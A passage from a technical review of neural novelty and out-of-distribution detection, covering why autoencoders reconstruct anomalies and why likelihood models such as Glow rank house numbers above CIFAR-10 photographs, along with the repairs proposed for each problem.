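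On MNIST, with one digit as the trained class and half of the test images from other digits, GPND had an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.928 for a plain autoencoder. At a threshold that accepted 95% of in-class digits, GPND wrongly accepted 8.9% of the others, compared with 23.7% for the autoencoder. The new score accounts for only part of the improvement. GPND also trains its decoder against an image discriminator, and without that discriminator the AUROC was 0.953, so about half of the AUROC gain came from a better decoder.

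Computing the derivatives takes about 20 milliseconds for a single image, or 0.55 milliseconds per image in a large batch, and a further matrix decomposition takes 4 milliseconds. GPND's latent size was also chosen by F1 score on a validation set, which requires some out-of-class examples, although the paper reports that sizes from 16 to 64 made little difference. The method may be hard to reproduce, since Yoon and colleagues tried to include it in their comparison and "failed to obtain sensible result".

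A density over codes cannot detect an out-of-class input that gets an ordinary code. The encoder compresses, so many inputs share each code. In the example, (1,2), (2,1) and (1.5,1.5) all have the same code. For such an input, GPND relies on the distance from the surface, as a plain autoencoder does.

### Interpolation between clusters

Now suppose the training points form two groups, one around (−5,−5) and one around (5,5), with nothing in between. The point (0,0) belongs to neither group, but its error is 0 because it lies on the line. An in-class point slightly off the line, such as (5,5.4), has a larger error, 0.08.

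Nonlinear autoencoders have the same difficulty, because a continuous decoder, like OCGAN's, also produces points in the gap between two groups of training data. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a one-number code on two separate patches of data, and it reconstructed points midway between the patches with lower error than some in-class points. Bouman and Heskes found the effect with both ReLU and sigmoid units, even though sigmoid units had prevented extrapolation.

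GPND is poorly suited to this case because it pushes its training codes towards a single Gaussian and then fits a single-peaked density to them. If two groups of codes lie on either side of the peak, GPND scores a code between them as especially normal.

Abati, Porrello and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Space Autoregression for Novelty Detection*, use a more flexible density. They train a second network h alongside the autoencoder to predict the numbers of the code one at a time, each from the ones before it:

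p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂|z₁) · p(z₃|z₁,z₂) · …

Each factor is a table of probabilities over 100 small intervals, so the density can have several peaks with low density between them. The density can also be low for an unusual combination of ordinary values. If the first two code numbers nearly always agree in training, a code in which they differ gets a low p(z₂|z₁).

The novelty score adds the reconstruction error to −log p(z), after rescaling both using held-out in-class examples. The same two terms make up the training loss, and this affects the encoder as well as h. Averaged over the training codes, the second term equals

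KL(p* ‖ h) + H(p*)

where p* is the true distribution of the codes and H is its entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. Training can lower this by making h more accurate or by making the codes more predictable. Abati and colleagues want both, because predictable codes should record only features that are common in the trained class. They expect an out-of-class input to get an ordinary code as a result, and its reconstruction to suffer because the code leaves out whatever was unusual about it.

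In the one-versus-rest protocol on MNIST, the model's AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.942 for a denoising autoencoder of the same design and 0.969 for a variational one. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.641, compared with 0.590 and 0.586. Most of the improvement over the denoising autoencoder came from a few classes. The AUROC rose from 0.401 to 0.580 for cars and from 0.389 to 0.548 for trucks, while the denoising autoencoder was slightly better for cats and ships. The density therefore helped most where reconstruction error had done worse than chance, but even there the results were only a little better than guessing.

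These tests do not show whether the density detected gaps between clusters, because the experimenters did not deliberately place any inputs there. The detector would still miss an input with both an ordinary code and a good reconstruction.

### Recombining familiar parts

Autoencoders can also accurately reconstruct inputs that lie far from any path between training examples. Because digits share strokes and curves, an autoencoder can learn to rebuild these parts without learning which combinations are valid. In *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019) suggested that autoencoders might rebuild anomalies because they share parts, such as local edges, with normal data.

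Yoon and colleagues tested this with digits whose upper or lower half was blanked out, and with images that joined the upper and lower halves of different digits. An autoencoder trained on normal MNIST digits had an AUROC of only 0.523 on the half digits and 0.761 on the joined ones.

They also tested real digits, reversing the one-versus-rest protocol by training on nine digits and treating the tenth as out-of-class. The plain autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.677. It did worst when the tenth digit was 1, scoring 0.131, which means it usually rebuilt a 1 better than the digits it had trained on. The other nine digits contain every stroke needed for a 1. The digits 4, 7 and 9 were also hard, perhaps because a 4 laid over a 7 looks rather like a 9.

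### Copying the input

A simpler explanation is that the network learns to return whatever it receives. You, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection*, call this an "identical shortcut". They trained one detector on 15 categories of industrial products, whereas earlier methods trained a separate detector for each. In this setting, popular reconstruction networks could rebuild both normal and defective products. According to *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment* (2024), this happens because the variety of the normal data drives the network to generalise to patterns it has never seen.

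UniAD makes copying harder in several ways. Its attention layers use learned queries, which are the same for every input, to select the parts of the input that each output draws on. It also hides each position's neighbourhood from the layer that has to rebuild that position, and adds noise to the features during training. In the test with 15 categories, UniAD scored 96.5% at detecting defective products, compared with 88.1% for the next-best method.

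Later papers question how well these measures work. *Continuous Memory Representation for Anomaly Detection* (2024) attributes limits in UniAD's performance to its use of the same queries for every kind of product. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) reports that adding noise does little to prevent copying on complex medical and industrial datasets.

In 2024, Cai and colleagues objected to copying as a general explanation. As Bouman and Heskes summarize it, they showed that a sufficiently small latent space prevents the problem. A small code should prevent literal copying, because with a code of d numbers, the decoder's outputs form a surface of at most d dimensions, which cannot contain every possible image. But a network that cannot copy everything can still rebuild many out-of-class inputs. The linear autoencoder in the example has one code number for two measurements, so it cannot copy (1,2), but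 it still returns (100,100) perfectly. Likewise, the MNIST network rebuilt foreign letters but failed to rebuild a shirt.

Bouman and Heskes tested the point on images by giving a convolutional autoencoder a code of only two numbers. They trained it on the digits 4, 5 and 7. Then they decoded points from all over the latent space, passed each resulting image through the network again and measured its error. One region well away from the codes of the training digits had very low errors. An image from it shared some features with the training digits but resembled none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. (These are presumably sums over pixels, since an average could not exceed 1.)

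They repeated the experiment with the digits 0 and 1 and found a low-error region between the two classes. An image from this region mixed features of both digits and had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for any training image was 1.61. Another low-error region contained 1s written at an unusual slant, which a detector should accept. The experiment therefore showed extrapolation, interpolation and useful generalisation in networks whose codes were too small to copy the input.

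The effect did not appear in every run. It depended on the choice of digits and on the random seed that set the network's initial weights. Some low-error regions disappeared after one epoch and came back after the next.

The gap between 0.014 and 8.47 is also partly due to how the images were made. A decoded image lies exactly on the decoder's surface. Real handwriting varies in far more ways than two numbers can describe, so even ordinary real 4s have large errors. A decoded image of an ordinary 4 might also score far below 8.47.

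The artificial images prove that the detector ranks some out-of-class inputs as more familiar than all of its training data, which is a serious problem if somebody can choose inputs to evade detection. They do not show how often such images occur in real handwriting or photographs. The held-out digits of Yoon and colleagues are better evidence on that question, because those 1s were real handwriting.

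Making the code too small also hurts detection. When Yoon and colleagues held out the digit 9, the plain autoencoder's AUROC was 0.626 with a code of two numbers, 0.825 with eight and 0.525 with 32. With too few numbers, the network presumably rebuilds even in-class digits poorly. Without out-of-class data, a user has no direct way to find the best size.

### A memory of normal codes

MemAE, the detector that Gong and colleagues introduced, prevents the decoder from using the input's own code. Between the encoder and decoder it has a memory of N learned codes, m₁ to m_N. It handles an input as follows:

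1. The encoder computes a code z.
2. MemAE compares z with every code in the memory and gives each a weight wᵢ. More similar codes get larger weights, and the weights add up to 1.
3. It sets weights below a small threshold to zero and rescales the rest.
4. The decoder receives the weighted average Σ wᵢmᵢ in place of z.

Training adjusts the memory together with the encoder and decoder, so the memory comes to hold typical in-class patterns. After training, the memory stays fixed. When Gong and colleagues trained MemAE on images of the digit 5 and gave it a 9, it returned a 5 of roughly the same shape, while the plain autoencoder returned a 9.

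The threshold in step 3 matters because the formula spreads the weights widely. With 100 codes in memory, a perfect match gets a weight of only about 0.07, even if all the other codes are as dissimilar as possible. Each of the others gets 0.0094, and together they outweigh the match. A threshold of 0.01 removes them. Without it, many small contributions together might rebuild an anomaly well.

MemAE should also prevent extrapolation in the latent space, since a weighted average of memory entries cannot lie outside the region they span. If that region corresponds to the line segment from (−5,−5) to (5,5), the decoder can never return (100,100). But MemAE could still fill a gap between clusters, since (0,0) is the average of the two ends. In the version for video, each memory entry describes a small area of the clip, so MemAE might also reconstruct an unusual arrangement of ordinary areas.

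The gains over a plain autoencoder were modest. AUROC rose from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST, from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.917 to 0.941 on the Ped2 pedestrian videos. On the two image datasets, a version without the threshold or the training term that favours sparse weights did nearly as well, at 0.973 and 0.606.

The main drawback of adding a memory is worse reconstruction of in-class inputs. According to *Improving unsupervised anomaly localization by applying multi-scale memories to autoencoders* (2020), restricting the decoder to combinations of stored codes greatly limits what the model can represent. Yoon and colleagues make the same objection, and Bouman and Heskes add that the memory makes the network harder to train. Gong and colleagues report that it adds only 0.4 milliseconds of running time per video frame.

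### Training on made-up anomalies

Training can also penalize copying by giving the network inputs it should not reproduce. According to Bouman and Heskes, Astrid and colleagues (2021) create artificial anomalies by adding adaptive noise to normal examples, then train the network to return the originals, much like a denoising autoencoder. OGNet uses blended images for a similar purpose, but to train a discriminator.

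Bouman and Heskes call the benchmark results promising but point out that Astrid and colleagues did not measure how much of the improvement came from preventing unwanted reconstructions.

There is reason to doubt that training with noise prevents extrapolation. Training the linear autoencoder to map points near the line to the nearest point on it, such as (1,2) to (1.5,1.5), changes nothing, because it already does this. If the noise goes in all directions and has a standard deviation of 0.4, the best linear network shrinks every reconstruction by about 1%. The point (100,100) then gets a squared error of about 2, the same as a point only 1.4 units off the line. Training on noisy points near the data improves the network's behaviour there, but affects distant inputs or gaps between clusters only indirectly.

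The results on held-out digits are consistent with this. In Yoon and colleagues' test, the ordinary denoising autoencoder averaged 0.731, a little better than the plain autoencoder's 0.677, but it did no better on the digit 1, where it scored 0.124. Larger or more varied artificial anomalies would cover more of the input space, but the experimenter would then have to guess what real anomalies look like.

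### The normalized autoencoder

Yoon and colleagues' own repair finds the inputs that the autoencoder wrongly rebuilds and trains against them. Their normalized autoencoder turns the reconstruction error s(x) into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−s(x)/T) / Ω

Here T is a constant that controls how quickly the density falls as the error grows. Ω is the sum of exp(−s(x)/T) over all possible inputs (an integral, if inputs are continuous), which makes the total probability 1. Training maximises the density of the training examples, so it minimises

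E_in[s(x)]/T + log Ω

The first term is the usual reconstruction loss. The second is a penalty that autoencoder training lacks, and it is large if the network reconstructs many inputs well, whether or not they are in-class.

Suppose there are only ten possible images, two of them in-class, and T is 1. One network rebuilds all ten perfectly. Another rebuilds the two in-class images perfectly but has an error of 5 on each of the other eight. Both have a reconstruction loss of 0 on the in-class images, so ordinary training does not favor either. With normalization, the first network gives each image a probability of 0.1, so its loss is log 10, about 2.3. For the second, Ω is 2 + 8e⁻⁵, about 2.05, so its loss is about 0.72.

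Summing over all possible inputs is infeasible for real images, so training estimates the effect of Ω from samples to which the model assigns high probability. Each step lowers the reconstruction error on training images and raises it on these samples. An out-of-class image that the model reconstructs well has a high density under the model, so it should appear among the samples, and training then makes its reconstruction worse.

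Finding the samples is the difficult part. Yoon and colleagues first search the latent space for codes that decode to images with low reconstruction error. They then refine the pixels of those images in small steps, each moving towards lower error and adding a little noise. Starting in the latent space helps because images that the autoencoder reconstructs well are usually close to ones the decoder can produce. The method resembles OCGAN's search for bad codes, but it looks for low reconstruction error and needs no classifier to judge the images.

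In the linear case, normalization rules out perfect extrapolation, because zero error along an entire line would make exp(−s(x)/T) equal 1 all along it and Ω infinite. Yoon and colleagues show that a linear normalized autoencoder whose code has at least as many dimensions as its input becomes a Gaussian with the covariance of the training data. Its score therefore amounts to the Mahalanobis distance, which is high for (100,100).

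The results on images were much better than for the plain autoencoder with the same architecture:

| Training data | Out-of-class inputs | Plain autoencoder | Normalized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine MNIST digits | The tenth digit (average) | 0.677 | 0.955 |
| All MNIST digits | Half digits | 0.523 | 0.999 |
| All MNIST digits | Joined halves of different digits | 0.761 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.175 | 0.920 |
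| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.655 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain grey images | 0.006 | 0.963 |

On the held-out digit 1, the AUROC rose from 0.131 to 0.919. These gains are the largest of any repair so far, and they extend to images made of recombined parts, which the other repairs hardly address. But in the CIFAR-10 tests, the model trained on all ten classes and the out-of-class images came from other datasets, so the results do not show whether the method can tell a truck from a car after training only on trucks. An out-of-class image that closely resembles an in-class one would also remain a problem, because training cannot raise the error on one without affecting the other.

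The gains depend almost entirely on the sampling. When Yoon and colleagues used the standard shortcut of starting the search from training images, the average on held-out digits was 0.679, about the same as for the plain autoencoder. That search stays close to the data, so it never finds the images further away that the autoencoder also reconstructs well. Another standard method, which continues the search from earlier samples, reached 0.682.

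The method also needs a fairly large code. Yoon and colleagues varied the code size while holding out the digit 9:

| Numbers in the code | Plain autoencoder | Normalized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.626 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 0.748 | 0.550 |
| 8 | 0.825 | 0.723 |
| 16 | 0.614 | 0.911 |
| 32 | 0.525 | 0.926 |
| 64 | 0.506 | 0.884 |
| 128 | 0.546 | 0.830 |
| 256 | 0.556 | 0.732 |

Normalization made the detector worse when the code had eight numbers or fewer. It therefore combines poorly with the small code that Cai and colleagues recommend to prevent copying. With larger codes, the normalized autoencoder is clearly better, and it tolerates a wider range of code sizes, but a user still has to choose a size. Yoon and colleagues chose their settings using an out-of-class dataset that did not appear in the test.

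Training is slow because each sample takes dozens of steps, and each step requires several passes through the network. One epoch on MNIST took ten minutes on a single high-end GPU, so the full 50 epochs took more than eight hours, after 100 epochs of ordinary training. Scoring a new input takes no longer than with a plain autoencoder. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) developed the approach further.

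Bouman and Heskes recommend a similar search as a check on any trained autoencoder. If the code has only two numbers, one can decode a grid of points and look at the images with low errors. For larger codes, they suggest using gradient steps to find badly wrong images that the network reconstructs well. The search needs no out-of-class data, but somebody has to judge whether each image belongs to the class. Even if the search finds no such images, they may exist where it did not look, as happened when Yoon and colleagues started their search from the training images.

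## When likelihood ranks foreign images above familiar ones, 2018 to 2024

Yoon and colleagues had to convert reconstruction error into a probability density, but some generative models provide a density directly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) point out in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that a density must total 1, so training cannot raise it for every image at once. Likelihood therefore seemed to avoid a weakness of reconstruction error, which training can lower for every image at once. Bishop had already put a threshold on density in 1994, and by 2018 neural networks could estimate densities for whole photographs.

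Two kinds of network compute the likelihood exactly, whereas a VAE gives only a bound. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts the pixels one at a time, each from the ones before it, and multiplies the resulting probabilities. A normalizing flow such as Glow uses an invertible network f, which turns an image x into a code z = f(x) with as many numbers as the image has. The codes should follow a standard Gaussian p_z, and the likelihood is

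log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. In one dimension, if f doubles all distances, the density at x is twice the density at its code.

### House numbers and photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, PixelCNN and a VAE on one image dataset, then computed the likelihood of images from another. The whole training dataset serves as the one class the models learn.

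They report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. For Glow, the averages were:

| Trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, training images | 2.902 |
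| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST (digits) | 1.833 |

Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, assigns a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its training images. The gap between the house numbers and the CIFAR-10 test images is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 dimensions of an image. The density at a typical house number is therefore about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density at a typical test photograph.

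The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods lay to the right of CIFAR-10's, so a few odd images did not cause the result. PixelCNN and the VAE also gave SVHN the higher likelihood, as did Glow models trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) or ImageNet photographs. A Glow trained on SVHN, however, did not rank CIFAR-10 above the house numbers. Averaging five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

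### Means and variances

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term caused the higher likelihoods. House numbers from SVHN had slightly less likely codes than photographs, as expected, but their volume terms were so much larger that their total likelihood was higher. To test this explanation, they trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, but SVHN still got the higher likelihood.

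This constant-volume version is simple enough to analyse. Let q be the distribution of OOD images and p* that of the training images, and suppose both have the same mean x₀. Approximating the model's log density by a quadratic around x₀ gives

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{ ∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*) }

where Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariances of the two sets of images. The first factor in the brackets is the curvature of the log density. If the log density has a peak at x₀, images that vary less stay closer to the peak and score higher on average. For example, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 fits data with those properties perfectly. But other data with mean 0 and variance 1 have an average log density 0.375 higher, because −x²/8 averages −0.125 for them and −0.5 for the original data.

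SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same mean, and SVHN has less variance in all three colour channels. With the measured variances, the difference becomes

(1/2σ²) (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

Here σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian, and α₁, α₂ and α₃ depend on the network's weights. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN for almost any weights. Nalisnick and colleagues summarise this by saying SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They also made images greyer, which reduces their variance, and the likelihood rose as predicted.

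They call the approximation crude. It holds only near the mean and does not cover the standard Glow, whose volume term varies. It is most useful as evidence that variance matters, since it also predicts the order of the datasets under the ImageNet model, but it does not explain why a flexible network with millions of weights behaves so much like a single Gaussian.

### High density and almost no samples

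Even a perfect density can be highest where no data occur. Take a standard Gaussian in d = 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Its log density is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

At the origin, the second term is 0. For a typical sample, ‖x‖² is about 3,072, because each of the 3,072 coordinates contributes 1 on average. The log density is therefore about 1,536 nats higher at the origin than at a typical sample (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits). Yet samples almost never fall near the origin. They lie about √3,072, or 55.4, away from it, and the chance that one falls within 50 is less than one in a trillion.

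Samples lie far from the origin because the volume available at distance r grows like r³⁰⁷¹. There is so much more volume at 55 than at 20 that it outweighs the lower density. Samples concentrate in a thin shell where the gain in volume and the loss in density balance. A threshold on density would still accept the origin as the most normal point, because density is highest there.

In their 2019 paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that something similar happens in image models. They drew samples from a Gaussian centred on an all-grey image, and none looked like the grey image. Their Fashion-MNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of anything they tested but never generated one.

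### The typicality test

Their remedy checks whether the likelihood of new images is normal, so it can reject images for being too likely. The region where a distribution's samples nearly always fall is its typical set, and there −log p(x) is close to its average value H, the entropy. The test works on a batch of M images:

1. Estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images.
2. Draw many batches of M images from held-out in-class data. For each batch, measure how far its average −log p(x) lies from H.
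3. Set the threshold so that 99% of these batches fall below it.
4. Reject a new batch if its average lies further from H than the threshold.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, it rejected 14% of MNIST batches of two and all batches of ten.

The test uses only likelihoods, so it fails when foreign images have the same likelihoods as familiar ones. A PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST gave letters from NotMNIST almost exactly the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test rejected only 1% of the NotMNIST batches, even with 25 images per batch. For a Glow trained on faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to H than that of new faces, so no threshold could have rejected the CIFAR-10 images and kept the faces.

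The Gaussian example also does not carry over directly to flows. Nalisnick and colleagues measured how far the flow's code for each image lies from the shell of radius √d. With a Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST, this method rejected 96% of two-image batches from NotMNIST but no MNIST batches, even with 25 images per batch.

Kirichenko and colleagues object to testing in batches because, in most applications, inputs do not arrive in groups that are either all in-class or all OOD. A single image gives the test much less evidence, since one unusual likelihood means little when the distributions overlap.

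Wang and colleagues generalised the idea in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020). Their test transforms each input into a sequence that should look like white noise if the input is in-class, and rejects inputs whose sequence does not. It worked well on the usual benchmarks. They conclude that the likelihood failures are not conclusive evidence of a badly fitted model, since the same models can support a good detector. But a test can also work well by compensating for a bad fit, as the later dispute over model error makes clear.

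### File size as a novelty score

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, noticed that images with high likelihoods were simple. They took images of pure noise, averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, and found that the likelihood rose at each step until each image was a single colour.

To measure complexity, they losslessly compressed each image and divided the file size in bits by the image's number of dimensions. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this number, L(x), and the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96. The models therefore ranked images much as a file-compression program would, generally giving higher likelihoods to images that compressed to smaller files.

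They then subtracted the complexity:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − L(x)

Suppose a photograph needs 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 4.6 under a general-purpose compressor, while a house number needs 2.4 and 2.9. Subtracting the compressor's figure from the model's gives scores of −1.1 for the photograph and −0.5 for the house number, so the house number now ranks as more novel. This happens because the model beats the compressor by a larger margin on the images it trained on than on house numbers.

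The table gives AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The third score is how far an image's log-likelihood is from the training average, which is the typicality test with a batch of one.

| OOD images | Low likelihood | Large file size | Distance from average | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
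| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.576 | 0.736 |

The distance from the average repairs the result on house numbers but makes faces harder to detect than plain likelihood does. Subtracting complexity helps on every row. (In a separate comparison, Serrà and colleagues list the typicality test at 0.420 on SVHN among other methods' AUROCs. That is the share of SVHN pairs it rejected at one threshold, so it is not comparable.)

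The gain is smallest where the OOD images most resemble the training images. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of other things from the same kind of source, and S(x) reached an AUROC of 0.736 on it. Much of what S(x) detects there may be only that the images are new to the model, because Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with the model's own training images, and on that comparison even new CIFAR-10 photographs had an AUROC of 0.618. With PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 was only 0.535.

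The score has no settings to tune apart from the choice of model and compressor, but that choice can decide the result. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC on MNIST was 0.997 with the FLIF compressor and 0.493 with JPEG2000. A better compressor should help in general, as Serrà and colleagues suggest, but a user without OOD examples could not measure how much the compressor affects detection.

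### Dividing out the background

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren, Liu and colleagues argue that background pixels cause models to assign foreign images higher likelihoods than familiar ones. An MNIST digit is mostly black, and a model trained on images of clothing against black backgrounds predicts black pixels very well.

They train a second model p₀ on copies of the training images with random changes. These changes should destroy the shape of the object but leave the general statistics of the background intact. The score is the log ratio of the two likelihoods. If an image consists of a background x_B and a foreground x_F that are independent, Salehi and colleagues write it as

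log [p(x_B) p(x_F)] − log [p₀(x_B) p₀(x_F)] ≈ log p(x_F) − log p₀(x_F)

The backgrounds cancel in the ratio if both models predict them equally well. A low ratio means the model trained on clean images predicts the foreground only slightly better than the other model, so the input is probably OOD. In their comparison, Serrà and colleagues reported that the ratio had an AUROC of 0.997 for MNIST against Fashion-MNIST and 0.912 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. Ren and colleagues also improved detection on genomic sequences, which have no picture background but do have general statistics that many organisms share.

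Serrà and colleagues object that the method needs a second trained model and two extra settings, and that nothing ensures the two models treat the background alike. Their own score is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that uses k bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. Its denominator comes from a universal image compressor, while the other method's comes from a model trained on altered images. A ratio is the best possible test if the denominator is the true distribution of the OOD inputs. Otherwise it may work well or badly, and a denominator that favours simple images suits benchmarks whose OOD images are simple.

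### What a flow learns about pixels

Subtracting complexity does not explain why the likelihood depends on it in the first place. Kirichenko and colleagues found an explanation in the layers of the flows. A coupling layer divides the pixels into two groups, leaves one group unchanged, and uses it to transform the other:

y = (x_change + t(x_keep)) · exp(s(x_keep))

A small network computes the shift t and the scale s from the unchanged pixels x_keep. The layer adds the sum of the s values to the log-likelihood, so training favours larger values of s. But a large scale also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, which makes the code less likely. A large scale therefore raises the overall likelihood only where −t predicts the changed pixels accurately.

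If the prediction is off by 0.01, a scale factor of 100 brings the error to 1 and adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the log-likelihood. If it is off by 0.25, a scale factor of 4 brings the error to 1 but adds only 1.4 nats. Likelihood is therefore higher when pixels are easier to predict. In the usual checkerboard arrangement, each changed pixel has unchanged neighbours of nearly the same colour, and a network trained on clothing can predict the pixels of a digit from their neighbours just as well.

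Kirichenko and colleagues then had each layer predict one half of the image from the other, so that it could not rely on neighbouring pixels. Although the network had trained only on clothing, the second layer still predicted the top half of MNIST digits almost perfectly, because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half. This shortcut resembles that of autoencoders that copy their input, since both work for images of any kind.

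A similar repair is to put a narrow bottleneck inside the small network, which makes it harder to pass the information on. With a bottleneck of 10 or 50 numbers, a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits. For a flow trained on faces, the same change narrowed the gap, but SVHN images still had slightly higher likelihoods.

Kirichenko and colleagues also show why the argument from normalization fails. The density must total 1, but the training loss depends only on its values at the training images. They prove that a density can keep those values and still be arbitrarily high at any finite set of other images. Tiny regions around the training images hold very little of the total probability, so the rest can be moved into equally tiny regions around the other images. This leaves the loss unchanged, so only the architecture and the training procedure determine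 which solution the network reaches.

Flows have enough capacity to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by training flows to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN. One-class detection rules out this method because only the CIFAR-10 images are available for training.

### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density would be an unreliable score even if the model were exactly right. Density depends on how one chooses to record the data. If an invertible function f converts one record into another, the density changes to

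p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 1 and 3 centimetres, and the density of side length x is x/4. The density is 0.75 at 3 centimetres and 0.25 at 1 centimetre, so the smallest cubes look most anomalous. If the factory records the volume x³ instead, the change-of-variables formula divides the density by 3x², which gives 0.028 for the largest cubes and 0.083 for the smallest. The largest cubes now look most anomalous, although the cubes are the same and both densities are correct.

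Le Lan and Dinh think that a detector with unlimited data should give the same verdict on a cube however one records it. Thresholds on density break this rule, and so does the typicality test. They show how badly in three steps:

- Some change of coordinates makes nearly any distribution uniform. The density is then the same everywhere, and neither method can single out any point.
- For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, stretching a single coordinate can make the new density equal to that score at every point. The new ranking can therefore be whatever one wants.
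- Requiring the data to follow a fixed distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, doesn't help. In two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one and leave the overall distribution unchanged.

The last result matters for flows, which are themselves changes of coordinates, trained to map images to codes with a standard Gaussian distribution. That distribution alone does not determine which images get codes near the center.

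They illustrate the problem with 15,625 coloured pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, about 16 are white, and one or two are a particular dark grey. (The paper prints the weight of white as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.) People see the white pixels as odd. But the blacks cover 1,000 times as much of the colour space as the white, so both have a density of about 0.001, and only the grey, at 0.0001, counts as an anomaly. The example is less convincing than the proofs, because the grey pixels are the rarest.

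Pixel coordinates are determined by camera sensors, colour processing and image resizing. They aren't chosen to fool a detector, but they also have nothing to do with what is anomalous, so pixel densities could be the right anomaly score only by luck.

Le Lan and Dinh's argument concerns densities over continuous quantities, whereas the PixelCNN of Nalisnick and colleagues assigns a probability to each of a finite number of pixel values. Relabelling those values does not change their probabilities, so the argument does not directly explain why PixelCNN still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to photographs. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their method does not apply directly to discrete data, though merging or splitting categories can have a similar effect.

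A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. The cube maker could divide by the density of a rival factory's cubes and get the same ranking whether measuring sides or volumes. This requires specifying what the rival's cubes are like, which Le Lan and Dinh regard as an advantage because it makes explicit an assumption that a plain density threshold hides. A plain threshold is the special case in which the density in the denominator is uniform in the data's original coordinates.

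### The case for model error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame the models instead. Nobody would expect to find a house number among CIFAR-10 photographs, however large the collection. If none would ever appear, the true density of house numbers is zero, and a perfect model would rank them all below every photograph, with an AUROC of 1. An invertible change of coordinates would not affect this ranking, because points with zero density would still have zero density afterward.

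"Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models" rejects the typical-set explanation because that explanation assumes that images of house numbers could come from the same distribution as CIFAR-10. If the two kinds of image overlapped, no detector could separate them perfectly, and a wrong model could detect outliers better than the true one. In one experiment, a trained Glow served as the true distribution, and a second Glow was trained on its samples. The second model detected faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the first.

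The choice of the typical set is also somewhat arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable long sequence of tosses is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75% heads. Replacing one of these with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly higher total probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore cannot justify rejecting the all-heads sequence. On this view, the typicality test works on SVHN because it corrects a known error of the model.

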